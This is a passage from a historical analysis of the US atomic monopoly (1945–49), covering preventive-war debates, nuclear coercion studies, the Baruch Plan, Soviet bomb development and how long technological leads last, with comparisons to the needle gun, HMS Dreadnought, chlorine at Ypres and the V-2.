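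The council also opposed a surprise attack on moral and practical grounds. It expected Americans to support the war once it had begun, but thought that responsibility for starting it this way would be "morally corrosive." It predicted that many people at home and even more abroad would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable international order afterwards. But if a Soviet attack was already on its way, the council wanted American forces to be ready to strike first.

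Legal objections seem to have mattered less to officials, although they were strong. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Some lawyers think a state may strike first, but Blitz points out that the traditional test requires a danger that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". US secretary of state Daniel Webster set this test in the 1840s, in a dispute with Britain over the sinking of an American ship. The danger from a Soviet bomb that was still years away would not have met it.

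NSC 68 was written after the monopoly ended, so it cannot prove why Truman held back before August 1949. But its military judgment matches the Harmon Report of May 1949, and its account of public opinion matches Truman's worries about Halfmoon. The council also acknowledged that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" an atomic attack to force agreements on the Soviet government. But a government can gain from a weapon it does not mention if its opponents fear it.

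### Eastern Europe, Iran and Berlin

Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would strengthen his position when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945. He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important, and the conference ended without agreement. In December the Soviet Union agreed to add a few non-communist ministers to the two governments, but this did not loosen its control. By the end of 1948 communists also ruled Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

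Although Iran looks more like a success, the evidence does not show that the bomb made Stalin withdraw his troops, though it may have made him more cautious. Soviet troops had occupied the north of Iran during the war and stayed past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946. They left by early May, after the United States protested and supported Iran's complaint at the United Nations. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of it. The Soviet Union also had a reason to leave, because Iran's prime minister had promised it a share in a new oil company. The Iranian parliament rejected the agreement in 1947.

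The Berlin crisis is the best evidence that the bomb influenced Soviet behavior. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the city's western sectors, and the United States and Britain supplied them by air. In July the United States sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, though many people assumed they were there for atomic attacks. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft, probably in part because Stalin feared war with a nuclear power. But that fear had not stopped him from starting the blockade, and the airlift's success is enough to explain why he lifted it in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

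In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the best-known account of Stalin's reaction, the historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, because Stalin did not want a war. It also made the Soviet Union less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. In Holloway's view, Stalin did not expect an American attack soon and worried more about attempts to intimidate him. Stalin told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war.

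Evidence about Stalin's motives is limited. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum in an interview that he had to rely on official statements, vague military writings and information from the American government until more material became available in the late 1980s. Still, his account fits all three cases, in which the Soviet Union avoided a direct attack on American forces and gave up almost nothing it already controlled.

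### Nuclear weapons and coercive threats

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which aims to make an opponent change its behaviour or give something up. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013), tests whether nuclear weapons help with compellence. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, gives a longer account.

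Sechser and Fuhrmann's data cover 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if refused. Several states made some of these threats jointly, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

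| Comparison | Nuclear challenger or advantage | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Success: nuclear challengers and non-nuclear challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Success: only the challenger had nuclear weapons, and all other cases | 16% | 33% |
| Estimated success, with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Estimated success against non-nuclear targets, with other factors held constant | 24% | 40% |
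| Challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allow for other factors, including the balance of conventional forces, the history of conflict between the two states and the importance of the issue, the overall difference in success between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could easily be due to chance. They find no sign that nuclear weapons help threats succeed, though they do not claim that the weapons make threats fail. They explain this by arguing that a bomb is a poor tool for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, and that using one over anything less than national survival would harm the challenger too much for the threat to be believable.

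There are only ten nuclear successes, and the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* notes that three of them concern a single event, in which the United States, Britain and France made Serb forces withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo. But the list of failures also contains joint threats, and counting each event once leaves the success rate at about a fifth. Six of the failures were South African threats against its neighbours in the 1980s, when its arsenal was still secret and so probably did not frighten them. Leaving these six out raises the success rate only to about 23 percent.

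CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, notes that Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in the same issue of the journal *International Organization*. He found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents are more likely to win crises. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he calls this result "strong and unambiguous" and reports that it holds both among all states and among nuclear-armed states alone. One explanation is that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent backs down first.

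The studies differ mainly because they count different events. Kroenig used a database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann cite research that found no coercive threat in about 85 percent of the database's cases. For example, the database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat in the Congo in 1964 because American aircraft helped rescue hostages and the Soviet Union condemned the operation. The United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Studies that use the database also often count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq rejected the demand to leave Kuwait and the United States had to fight.

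Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure better suits the question of whether a monopoly lets its holder dictate to others, but a success rate does not measure bargaining power directly. Another contributor to Duck of Minerva imagines strong states that demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 percent, each succeeding half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much on average. Nuclear states might likewise demand more than other states do.

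Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that only 51 percent of demands by nuclear states concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of those by other states. So nuclear states did not choose more important subjects, but they may still have asked for more within each one. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raises the further difficulty that states with greater ambitions or more dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons in the first place.

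Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a middle position. They find that 30 percent of attempts at nuclear compellence succeed. They argue that the nuclear balance has little effect on which side wins because states usually take each other's weapons into account before they enter a crisis. In their view, a large advantage should help when a state could not have avoided the confrontation.

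None of these studies is strong evidence about 1945–1949. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear states includes no American threat before 1964, and a study of threats cannot show what would have happened if Truman had made more of them. Most of their cases in which only one side had nuclear weapons also come from later years, when the target could look to another nuclear power for protection. But the results do count against the assumption that a weaker opponent will normally give in to a nuclear state's demands.

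### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly in exchange for international control. The idea came from a March 1946 report by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company, with help from Oppenheimer and other advisers. They did not think inspectors could prevent cheating if each country ran its own nuclear industry, since the same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants, and spread the plants among different countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own with which to respond.

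Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the proposal, announced a revised version at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violations and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any agreement on inspection. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of the year, but it could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Negotiations continued until 1948 without success.

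Each government asked the other to take the greater risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement had then broken down, the United States would have kept its monopoly and learned the locations of the Soviet plants, which Harmon's committee still did not know in 1949. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The Soviet Union also expected supporters of the American plan to outvote it in any international body. Russell, who at first welcomed the American plan, later complained that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Soviet Union would reject.

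Dropping Baruch's rule on the veto would probably not have been enough to win Soviet agreement. Even the original report required Stalin to let foreigners own and run mines and factories inside the Soviet Union. In exchange, he would have ended an American advantage that his scientists were already working to remove. The National Security Council paper NSC 68 later stated that effective control would require a change in the Soviet system.

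By 1950 the council was not sure that the United States should accept such a deal either. Giving up atomic weapons would have disarmed the United States more than the Soviet Union, whose strength lay in its army. If the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed to effective control of both atomic and conventional weapons without changing its other policies, the council wanted to "consider very carefully" whether to accept. This gives some support to historians who doubt that the American offer was ever serious, although it does not show what Truman wanted in 1946.

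### Why the United States held back

Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* reports that the political scientist George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), argues that the United States did not turn its monopoly into control because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Quester finds few public advocates of preventive war, but his longer list of people who favoured it in some form includes Winston Churchill, Leslie Groves, Curtis LeMay, Russell and von Neumann.

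The same democracy had burned Japanese cities and dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, so Quester's explanation must depend on the difference between starting a war and fighting one. Truman's words about "aggressive purposes" and Allen's prediction about American casualties suggest that officials thought the public would make that distinction. If Stalin thought so too, that would also help explain why the bomb gave the United States so little leverage in peacetime.

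Another explanation is that the United States held back because an attack would probably have failed. On this view, even a president with no moral objections would have had too few bombs, too few trained crews and no way to protect Western Europe. Military weakness seems sufficient to explain why the United States did not attack before 1949. It is less convincing as the whole explanation, because the government chose to demobilise and to keep defence budgets too low to carry out its own war plans.

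American leaders also had an alternative that seemed cheaper and safer. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan argued for patiently containing the Soviet Union until it changed. He thought Soviet leaders were in no hurry to expand, and he warned that public threats could make it impossible for them to back down, as Blitz recounts. Under this strategy, the United States used its monopoly to protect what it had. The council believed that the monopoly discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, which gave the region time to recover.

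Moral reluctance, military weakness and the appeal of containment probably reinforced one another. A government that did not intend to attack had less reason to pay for a large atomic force, and without one an attack looked even less attractive. This makes it hard to know what Truman would have done with several hundred bombs in 1946.

Winning a preventive war might not have preserved the monopoly for long. Blackwell reports that Quester judged such a war to be "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. The physics was no longer secret, and Britain had decided in 1947 to build its own bomb. The United States would have had to occupy or inspect a defeated Soviet Union indefinitely, and then decide what to do about every other country that could build a reactor. Russell's answer was a world government, which neither Truman nor Stalin would accept.

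## How long a lead lasts

American leaders probably found restraint easier because they thought they had plenty of time. In August 1949, most of them expected the United States to remain the only nuclear power for several more years. But the imitation lag, the time between the leader's first working example and a rival's, was 49 months. Their reasons for misjudging it help show what does and does not slow a rival down.

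### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

According to War on the Rocks, Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, because he did not think Soviet industry could support the work. Truman thought the Soviets would never succeed. Intelligence analysts expected a bomb sooner, but *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their forecasts became less accurate as they refined them.

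| Forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| American intelligence, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| American intelligence, June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| CIA, December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| CIA, July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| British intelligence, July 1948 | January 1951 |
| CIA, 24 August 1949 | Same as July 1948 |

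The Soviet test took place five days after the last of these reports. Houghton notes in a dissertation on the episode that, measured from 1945, the Soviet Union had built its bomb in half the time American intelligence had predicted. The analysts also underestimated how fast the Soviet stockpile would grow. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, put the largest possible stockpile in 1955 at 50 bombs, but the Soviet Union had about 100 by 1953, according to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001).

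The June 1947 estimate came closest. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had just started a small experimental reactor, as the United States had in December 1942, and would continue at the American pace. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, had actually started his reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and Stalin had kept it secret. The United States took 31½ months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb, and the Soviet Union took 32. If the analysts had known when Kurchatov's reactor started, their method would have given a date in early August 1949.

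Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable because the Soviet Union could draw on espionage, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. These advantages seem to have done little more than make up for the weaker Soviet economy. The Soviet Union got from its first reactor to its first bomb no faster than the United States had.

### Uranium and plutonium

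Later in 1947, the analysts pushed back their forecast, mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had reserves of about 2,200 tons.

Good evidence contradicted this. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Metal this pure was useful for extracting uranium from its ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys.

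Shamberg's figures from Russian histories show how wrong the surveys were as a guide to supply.

| Year | Uranium from Soviet Central Asia (tons) | Uranium from Eastern Europe (tons) | Total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 583 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 1,179 |

The estimate based on calcium, sixty tons a month or 720 a year, was roughly right. Steury emphasises Urals deposits unknown to the analysts. But at least three quarters of the uranium in Shamberg's figures came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland, so even a perfect survey of Soviet territory would have missed it.

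The analysts were still right that a shortage of uranium held the Soviet programme back, at least early on. In 1945 donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down from mines in the Pamir mountains. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of pure uranium for his first reactor, more than Soviet mines could supply. He got it because Soviet search teams had found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany at the end of the war.

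After that, the bottleneck was plutonium. The first production reactor started in June 1948, but it kept breaking down and, according to the Nuclear Museum, didn't run satisfactorily until the autumn. Engineers had to shut it down for repairs from January to March 1949. The bomb's designers had solved their main problems by January and spent the next months on tests. The plutonium parts were ready only at the beginning of August, and the bomb was tested later that month. The government had originally wanted an experimental bomb by September 1947, so the programme ran two years late even though it had priority for the country's resources.

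### Espionage and the value of knowing it works

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the first Soviet bomb, admitted in 1992 that it was a replica of the American one. He said that getting a bomb quickly mattered most, and that using anything but the tested American design for the first explosion would have been irresponsible.

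Estimates of how much time espionage saved range from one year to about three. Shamberg cites Russian publications that credit the American design with saving a year. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's book, says that without any intelligence the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. The higher estimate includes intelligence on much more than the design. In a July 1943 memorandum, Kurchatov reviewed 237 American reports on subjects such as isotope separation, reactors and uranium chemistry. The reports helped him avoid methods that would not work, which was valuable because the Soviet Union lacked the resources to try everything at once.

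Stolen documents were only useful to people who could check them. Kurchatov feared that some were fakes meant to mislead him, and the designers had to verify the American plan with their own calculations and experiments. By the end of 1948, about 300 German specialists and skilled workers were also in the Soviet Union. Some helped purify uranium, but none helped design the bomb. Copying the American plan also delayed a better Soviet design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1951. That bomb was about half as heavy as the copy and twice as powerful.

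When the United States bombed Hiroshima, it revealed the most valuable fact about the atomic bomb, which was that it worked. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, had suspected that the reports from America were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on a hopeless project. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the bombing, so he avoided the risk that American and German leaders had faced a few years earlier, when nobody knew whether any amount of money would be enough. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet programme.

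The American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945. Soviet scientists had a translation by the end of the year, and it persuaded them to adopt gaseous diffusion as their main method of enriching uranium. Physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, so Time's *Striking Twelve* insisted that there was no "atomic secret" to lose. But building a working diffusion plant took more than knowing the basic science.

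### Britain, France and China

Britain was not the second country to build an atomic bomb, although its scientists had helped build the first, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. About twenty of them had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who later led the design of the British weapon. The United States stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain in 1946, but these scientists still had the knowledge they had gained there.

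| Country | Decision to build a bomb | First fission test | Years from decision to test | Years after Trinity | First hydrogen bomb test of a megaton or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3¾ | – | November 1952 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 | 4 | November 1955 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5¾ | 7 | November 1957 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 | 14½ | August 1968 |
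| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9¾ | 19 | June 1967 |

Some of the decision dates are debatable, particularly France's, because it committed itself in stages and its government did not order a test until 1958. But the table shows that a long imitation lag can have two different causes. France was more than ten years behind the Soviet Union mostly because it started more than nine years later. China took much longer to build its bomb after deciding to. It was far poorer than the others, and the Soviet Union, which had been helping it build nuclear plants, withdrew its specialists in 1960.

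After deciding to build a bomb, Britain took nearly two years longer than the Soviet Union to test one, even though its scientists knew more about the American bomb at the start. The British government gave the project high priority but could not assign nearly as many workers to it as the Soviet Union did. The first British reactor for making plutonium did not start until October 1950.

China then went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in under three years, faster than any of the others, and overtook France. A country that develops one technology later than its rivals may still develop the next one before some of them.

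### Bostrom's list of races

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also examines imitation lags, listing when different countries first achieved several strategic technologies. Its table gives only years, so a gap of a few months can look like a year. The version below gives fuller dates for four of those technologies.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
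| Hydrogen bomb, any type, test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage, test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads, deployment | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, around the end of 1974 | about 54 months |

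The hydrogen bomb appears twice because historians disagree about which Soviet test to count. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, and Bostrom both follow the usual practice of treating the Soviet test of 12 August 1953 as the end of the American lead. But the two countries had built different devices. In the American device, which released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT, radiation from a fission bomb compressed a separate stage of fusion fuel. Engineers could make the explosion larger by enlarging that stage.

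The Soviet device followed a design by Andrei Sakharov, with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission bomb. It exploded with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, with most of the energy coming from fission, and the design could not be scaled up very far. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955.

The lag also depends on whether the weapons were usable. The American device of 1952 weighed around 80 tons and needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid, so no bomber could carry it. The Soviet device of 1953 was small enough for an aircraft, so for a short time that year the Soviet Union arguably had the better weapon. The United States tested a two-stage bomb of practical size in March 1954, 20 months before the Soviet Union did. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was nine months, 20 months or three years, depending on which tests are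 compared. The 20-month figure is probably the most useful for military purposes, because it compares weapons that both sides could deliver and scale up.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb was not mainly an imitation of the American one. In 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Kurchatov about using a fission bomb to ignite fusion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, and a Soviet group was working on the theory by June 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union were also both preparing satellites well before the first launch. Lags tend to be short when the rival is already working on the same technology. The Soviet fission bomb took longer partly because Stalin had waited to see whether the American one would work.

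### Three explanations of why copying is slow

Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of new weapons by how much money and how much reorganisation they require. The financial burden is greatest when a weapon is expensive and has no commercial use to help cover the expense. Reorganisation may mean that an established army or navy has to change how it trains, promotes and fights. Rich states can copy a weapon that is merely expensive, but even they may fail to adopt one that requires a different kind of organisation. Horowitz puts nuclear weapons among the innovations that require a great deal of money but comparatively little reorganisation, and aircraft carriers among those that require a lot of both.

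Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying has become harder as weapons have become more complex. A modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that a small fault in one can ruin the performance of the whole aircraft. Engineers learn to find these faults through years of work on similar systems. In their view, a country could steal the blueprints of a stealth fighter through hacking and still be unable to build one.

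Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They concluded that much of what designers know is judgment that isn't written down and is learned by working alongside experienced colleagues. If this is right, stolen documents are less useful than they appear, and a country that stopped designing weapons for a generation would gradually lose the ability to make them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that most later nuclear programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though everyone working on them knew that a bomb was possible.

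The three explanations differ on how quickly a rich and determined rival can catch up. Horowitz would expect it to do so fairly quickly with any weapon that does not require much reorganisation. Gilli and Gilli would expect the rival to fail for years if the weapon is complex enough, however much the rival spends. MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect the same wherever practical experience matters, even if the weapon has relatively few parts.

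For the fission bomb, comparing Britain with the Soviet Union supports Horowitz. The Soviet Union, with documents and a much larger workforce, was faster than Britain, which had people with first-hand experience of the American design. Unwritten know-how still mattered, since Soviet scientists had to repeat much of the work, but they could acquire it while the plants were being built. Lacking it would have been a more serious obstacle if fissile material had been easy to get.

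Cost explains only part of the bomb's spread. North Korea tested one in 2006, while Japan and West Germany, both far richer, never built any. Horowitz can reply that money determines which states are able to copy a weapon, but whether they want to depends on politics.

Missiles with several separately aimed warheads fit Gilli and Gilli's explanation better. By 1970 the Soviet Union had plenty of money, missiles and warheads, yet it still took about four and a half years to follow. These missiles depend on small onboard computers and very accurate guidance, in which the United States had more experience. But this is only one case, and the Soviet Union had other priorities in the 1960s, such as building enough ordinary missiles to match the American force. A better test would be a weapon that a rich state with stolen designs has tried hard to copy for a long time. Gilli and Gilli offer the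 example of China's efforts to build engines for its stealth fighters, which supports their view. Each explanation is probably right about a different kind of weapon. A determined rival can estimate what it has to spend when the main obstacle is a large and expensive plant, but it is much harder to predict how long it will take to gain the necessary experience.

### The usable interval

A long imitation lag is of little use to a leader that spends most of it building up its forces. None of these writers combines the two in a formula, but a simple subtraction shows how they fit together:

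**usable interval = time until a rival matches, counters or deters the capability − scaling time**

The leader's scaling time and the rival's response time both start with the leader's first working example. The scaling time ends when the leader has enough weapons in service to decide a war. The response time ends when the rival responds, or at the earliest response if it can respond in more than one way. If the response time is shorter than the scaling time, the leader never has a usable interval.

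The table applies this to the American monopoly, counting months from the Trinity test in July 1945. It uses the number of bombs in American war plans as a rough measure of how many were enough.

| Assumption | Time until the rival's response | Scaling time | Usable interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough bombs for the Trojan plan (March 1949) | 49 | 44 | 5 months |
| Enough bombs for the Offtackle plan (mid-1950) | 49 | about 60 | none |
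| The threat to Western Europe deterred the United States from the start | 0 | 44 | none |
| Wartime production had continued, with Trojan's bombs ready in spring 1947 | 49 | 21 | 28 months |
| What the CIA's most probable date implied in 1948 | 96 | 44 | 52 months |

Five months is generous because it counts bombs but not bombers and crews, and because Harmon's committee did not expect Trojan to force a surrender. The third row may overstate the power of the Soviet army, since a president might have accepted the temporary loss of Western Europe in a war he expected to win. But the National Security Council did count that loss as a reason against starting a war.

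A single test arguably did not give the Soviet Union a deterrent. Its first production bombs, in 1950, did not go to the armed forces. Technicians took them apart and stored them at the weapons laboratory. In 1953 the Soviet Union had about 100 weapons and the United States had 1,169. If the decisive advantage ends only when the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, it lasted some way into the 1950s, and the United States had a better chance of winning a war in 1951 than in 1948.

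As a decisive strategic advantage, though, the American lead ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949, or even a little earlier. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in the way that mattered most, with the plants, the trained people and a working design, at sites the United States could not reliably find.

As the last row of the table shows, American leaders who relied on the CIA's most probable date would have wrongly expected more than four usable years after the spring of 1949. They might not have noticed the mistake at once, because Stalin did not announce his test. According to the National Security Archive, the American network for detecting foreign nuclear explosions had been operating routinely only since that spring.

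Stalin seems to have made much the same calculation. He told Boris Chirkov, who ran the Central Asian uranium mines, that the Americans had only a few bombs and would need about five years to arm their air force with them. They would then want to dictate terms, so the Soviet Union had to have its own bomb by that time. Chirkov recorded this in a memoir, and hindsight may have shaped his account. But if it is accurate, the two times in the formula were not independent, because Stalin based his deadline on how quickly he expected the Americans to build up. A faster American build-up might have made him push the Soviet programme harder, though he could not have made the plutonium arrive much sooner.

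## Other military technologies compared

The atomic bomb gave the United States a usable interval of a few months at best, although it was thousands of times more powerful per kilogram than TNT and the Soviet Union needed 49 months to copy it. Seven other cases help show how unusual that was. For each, this section covers the size of the jump, the cost of entry and expansion, the scaling time, how soon rivals matched or countered the weapon, and what it decided. The first four cases are contests between comparable powers, and the last three are between a strong power and a much weaker one. None of these weapons gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage over every rival, so this section applies a lower test: whether the weapon decided a war.

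### The needle gun and the Chassepot

In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks and pushed it out of German politics. Prussian infantry carried the Dreyse needle gun, a rifle that loaded at the rear of the barrel. A soldier could fire it about six times a minute and reload lying down. Austrian soldiers carried the Lorenz rifle, which was better at long range but slower to load. They had to push each bullet down the muzzle, usually standing up, and fired once or twice a minute.

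At Podol, on the night of 26–27 June, the Prussians lost 130 men and the Austrians 1,052, about half of them prisoners. At Náchod on 27 June, the Prussians lost 1,122 men and the Austrians 5,719. The main battle came at Königgrätz on 3 July, between two armies of more than 200,000 men each. The Prussians lost about 9,000 men and the Austrians between 31,000 and 43,000, including prisoners.

Austrian tactics added to the needle gun's advantage. After losing to France in 1859, the Austrian army had neglected marksmanship in favour of bayonet charges, which gave up the longer range of its Lorenz rifle and brought the men close to a faster-firing enemy. But on 24 June 1866 another Austrian army with the same rifle beat the Italians, who also had muzzle-loaders, at Custoza. The tactics could therefore work against some opponents, and the needle gun was probably a large part of why they failed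 so badly in Bohemia.

Prussia took about 25 years to produce the needle gun at scale. The king ordered 60,000 in 1840, but the factory had made only 45,000 by 1848, and the army had 270,000 in 1866. Prussia could take this long because its rivals knew about the rifle and did not want it. The British army tested it around 1850 and found it too delicate. When Austria fought beside Prussia against Denmark in 1864, an Austrian general heard Prussian officers worry that their men fired all their ammunition too early.

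Königgrätz changed their minds, and eight weeks after the battle France adopted its own breech-loader, the Chassepot. It had about a million of them when it went to war with Prussia in July 1870. The Chassepot had about twice the needle gun's effective range. At St Privat on 18 August, the Prussian Guard advanced up an open slope into Chassepot fire and lost about 8,000 men, most of them in under half an hour.

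France lost the war anyway. The German states mobilised faster, and their steel breech-loading cannon outclassed the French bronze muzzle-loaders. German gunners learned to shell French infantry from beyond the range of its rifles. At Sedan, two weeks after St Privat, the gunners helped trap an army of about 100,000 men, which surrendered along with Napoleon III. Prussia had countered the Chassepot without a comparable rifle, which it adopted only in 1871, after the war.

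### HMS *Dreadnought*

The Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, 14 months after starting to build it. The ship had ten heavy guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, while most earlier battleships had four. Its steam turbines made it about three knots faster than most of its predecessors. It cost £1.78 million, only about 8 percent more than the older type of battleship that Britain was still building. A navy that already built battleships could therefore start building the new type for little extra money.

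When *Dreadnought* appeared, Britain had more than forty older battleships and Germany had about twenty. The new ship made all of them second-rate, so Germany could start again much less far behind. Critics accused Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, of throwing away Britain's lead. Fisher reasonably answered that somebody else would soon have built such a ship. The American Congress had authorised two battleships with only heavy guns in March 1905, and Japan began one that May, though a shortage of guns forced it to change the design.

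Germany began no new battleships for nearly two years while it worked out how to respond. It commissioned its first dreadnought, as people came to call ships of this type, in October 1909, 34 months after Britain. Britain's lead was real, but for the first two years it consisted mostly of one battleship. By October 1909 Britain still had only four, plus three battlecruisers, which were faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour.

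The new battleships forced Germany to widen the Kiel Canal, which it finished doing in the summer of 1914. They were expensive for Britain too, and its annual naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1906 to about £51 million in 1914. When war came, Britain had about twenty dreadnought battleships to Germany's thirteen. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, the British lost over 6,000 men and the Germans about 2,500, but the German fleet withdrew and the British blockade continued. *Dreadnought* itself missed the battle, and the only enemy vessel it sank in the war was a submarine it rammed in 1915. Britain kept control of the sea because it had gone on building more ships than Germany, and having built the first dreadnought mattered little by then.

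### Chlorine at Ypres

On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres released about 150 tons of chlorine from more than 5,700 cylinders towards the French lines. Two French divisions fled, leaving a gap about four miles wide. Within hours the Germans had advanced about two miles and captured about 2,000 prisoners and 50 guns. Allied reports at the time put deaths from the gas at 5,000, but later estimates are closer to 1,000.

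The Germans had very few reserves behind the attack. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, saw it mainly as a trial of the gas and a distraction while he moved troops to the Russian front. The attackers had only crude protection against the gas and were reluctant to follow the cloud closely. They dug in at nightfall, and Canadian and British troops moved into the gap. When the Germans gassed the Canadians two days later, many of the defenders held wet cloths over their faces and kept fighting.

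Germany could easily make a weapon of chlorine because its chemical industry already produced it, and the attack came only a few months after the proposal. But defending against the gas was even easier. Allied troops had improvised masks within days and better ones over the summer. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September, five months after Ypres. The wind in Flanders blows more often from the west, so the weapon suited the Allies at least as well as the Germans.

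Germany probably would not have won the war by waiting to use gas until it had more troops ready to follow the attack. With several fresh divisions it might well have taken Ypres, and perhaps threatened the Channel ports, but winning the war would have needed many more breakthroughs, each against an enemy who now expected gas. Although both sides went on to use far more poisonous chemicals, gas killed about 90,000 people, roughly one percent of the war's military dead.

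### The V-2

The German V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. It carried about a ton of explosive some 200 miles and came down faster than sound, so nobody could shoot it down or hear it coming. It first flew successfully in October 1942, and the German army began firing it at Paris and London in September 1944. By the time the attacks ended in March 1945, German crews had launched about 3,200 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp, and killed some 5,000 people. At least 10,000 prisoners died in the camps that supplied labour to build the missiles.

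The V-2 cost about $500 million to develop and produce, by the usual estimate. That was a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, in a much smaller economy. The cost per death was about $100,000, four times the figure for Britain's bombing of Germany. The cost per pound of explosive, averaged over all the missiles launched, was nearly $80, compared with Oppenheimer's figure of $10 for delivery by bomber.

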